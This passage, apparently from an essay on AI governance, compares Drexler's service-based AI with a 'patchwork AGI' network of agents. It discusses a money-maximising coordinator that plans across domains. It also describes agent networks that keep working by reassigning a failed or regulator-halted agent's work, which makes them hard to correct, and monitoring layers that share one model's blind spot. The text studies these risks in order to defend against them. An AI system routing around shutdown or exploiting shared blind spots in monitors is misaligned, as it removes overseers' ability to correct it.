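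This blurs the contrast between services and agents, but broad ability is different from having a goal. A city's economy can build a bridge or stage an opera without having any goal of its own. A network of services becomes dangerous in the way a general agent is if something in it keeps pursuing an open-ended goal. The simplest case is a coordinating program told to make as much money as possible. Drexler says this kind of system presents particularly difficult problems. Each specialist would still have a limited task, but the coordinator would plan across domains. Testers would miss the danger if they examined only the specialists, but they might find it by testing the coordinator.

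A network without a coordinator would be harder to judge. Tomašev and colleagues think general ability could emerge even there, if agents can find one another and buy the skills they lack. To keep the network working, the agents would send a failed agent's work to others, and they would do the same if a regulator shut one down. The network could then be hard to correct even though no part of it resisted. Like Critch's production web, it would be what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process, but with narrower components.

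So far this is a hypothesis. The simulated pricing programs lost most of their collusive profit when they were paired with unfamiliar partners, which suggests that programs don't coordinate smoothly just because they can interact. Networks of language models may coordinate better because the models can exchange messages that specify what each one requires.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) treats the patchwork hypothesis as a challenge to evaluating one identifiable agent in isolation. It adds that even a single AGI would operate among less capable agents, institutions and people, and that governing this mixture would require new mechanisms. If so, rules for whole systems are necessary whichever kind of AI arrives first.

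Tomašev and colleagues propose running agents in artificial markets that are separate from the open internet, real finance and critical infrastructure, with people checking outputs before they take effect. Market rules would be one layer of protection, alongside safety requirements for each agent, monitoring and regulation. They note that the layers work well together only if their failures are largely uncorrelated. Four layers that each independently miss a tenth of threats would together let through one in 10,000. But if all four rely on the same AI model and it has a blind spot covering 1% of threats, at least one in 100 would get through.

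The two proposals also differ on how similar the systems should be. Tomašev and colleagues mention that agents can be copies of one model, which may reduce conflicts between their aims and make them easier to coordinate. Drexler wants the systems to differ so that they catch one another's errors. A network of copies might be more productive but worse at detecting its own errors.

Keeping the artificial markets separate would be difficult too. A firm that let its agents trade or write to customers directly would be faster than rivals that waited for a person to check every output, so the separation would probably last only if the law required it.
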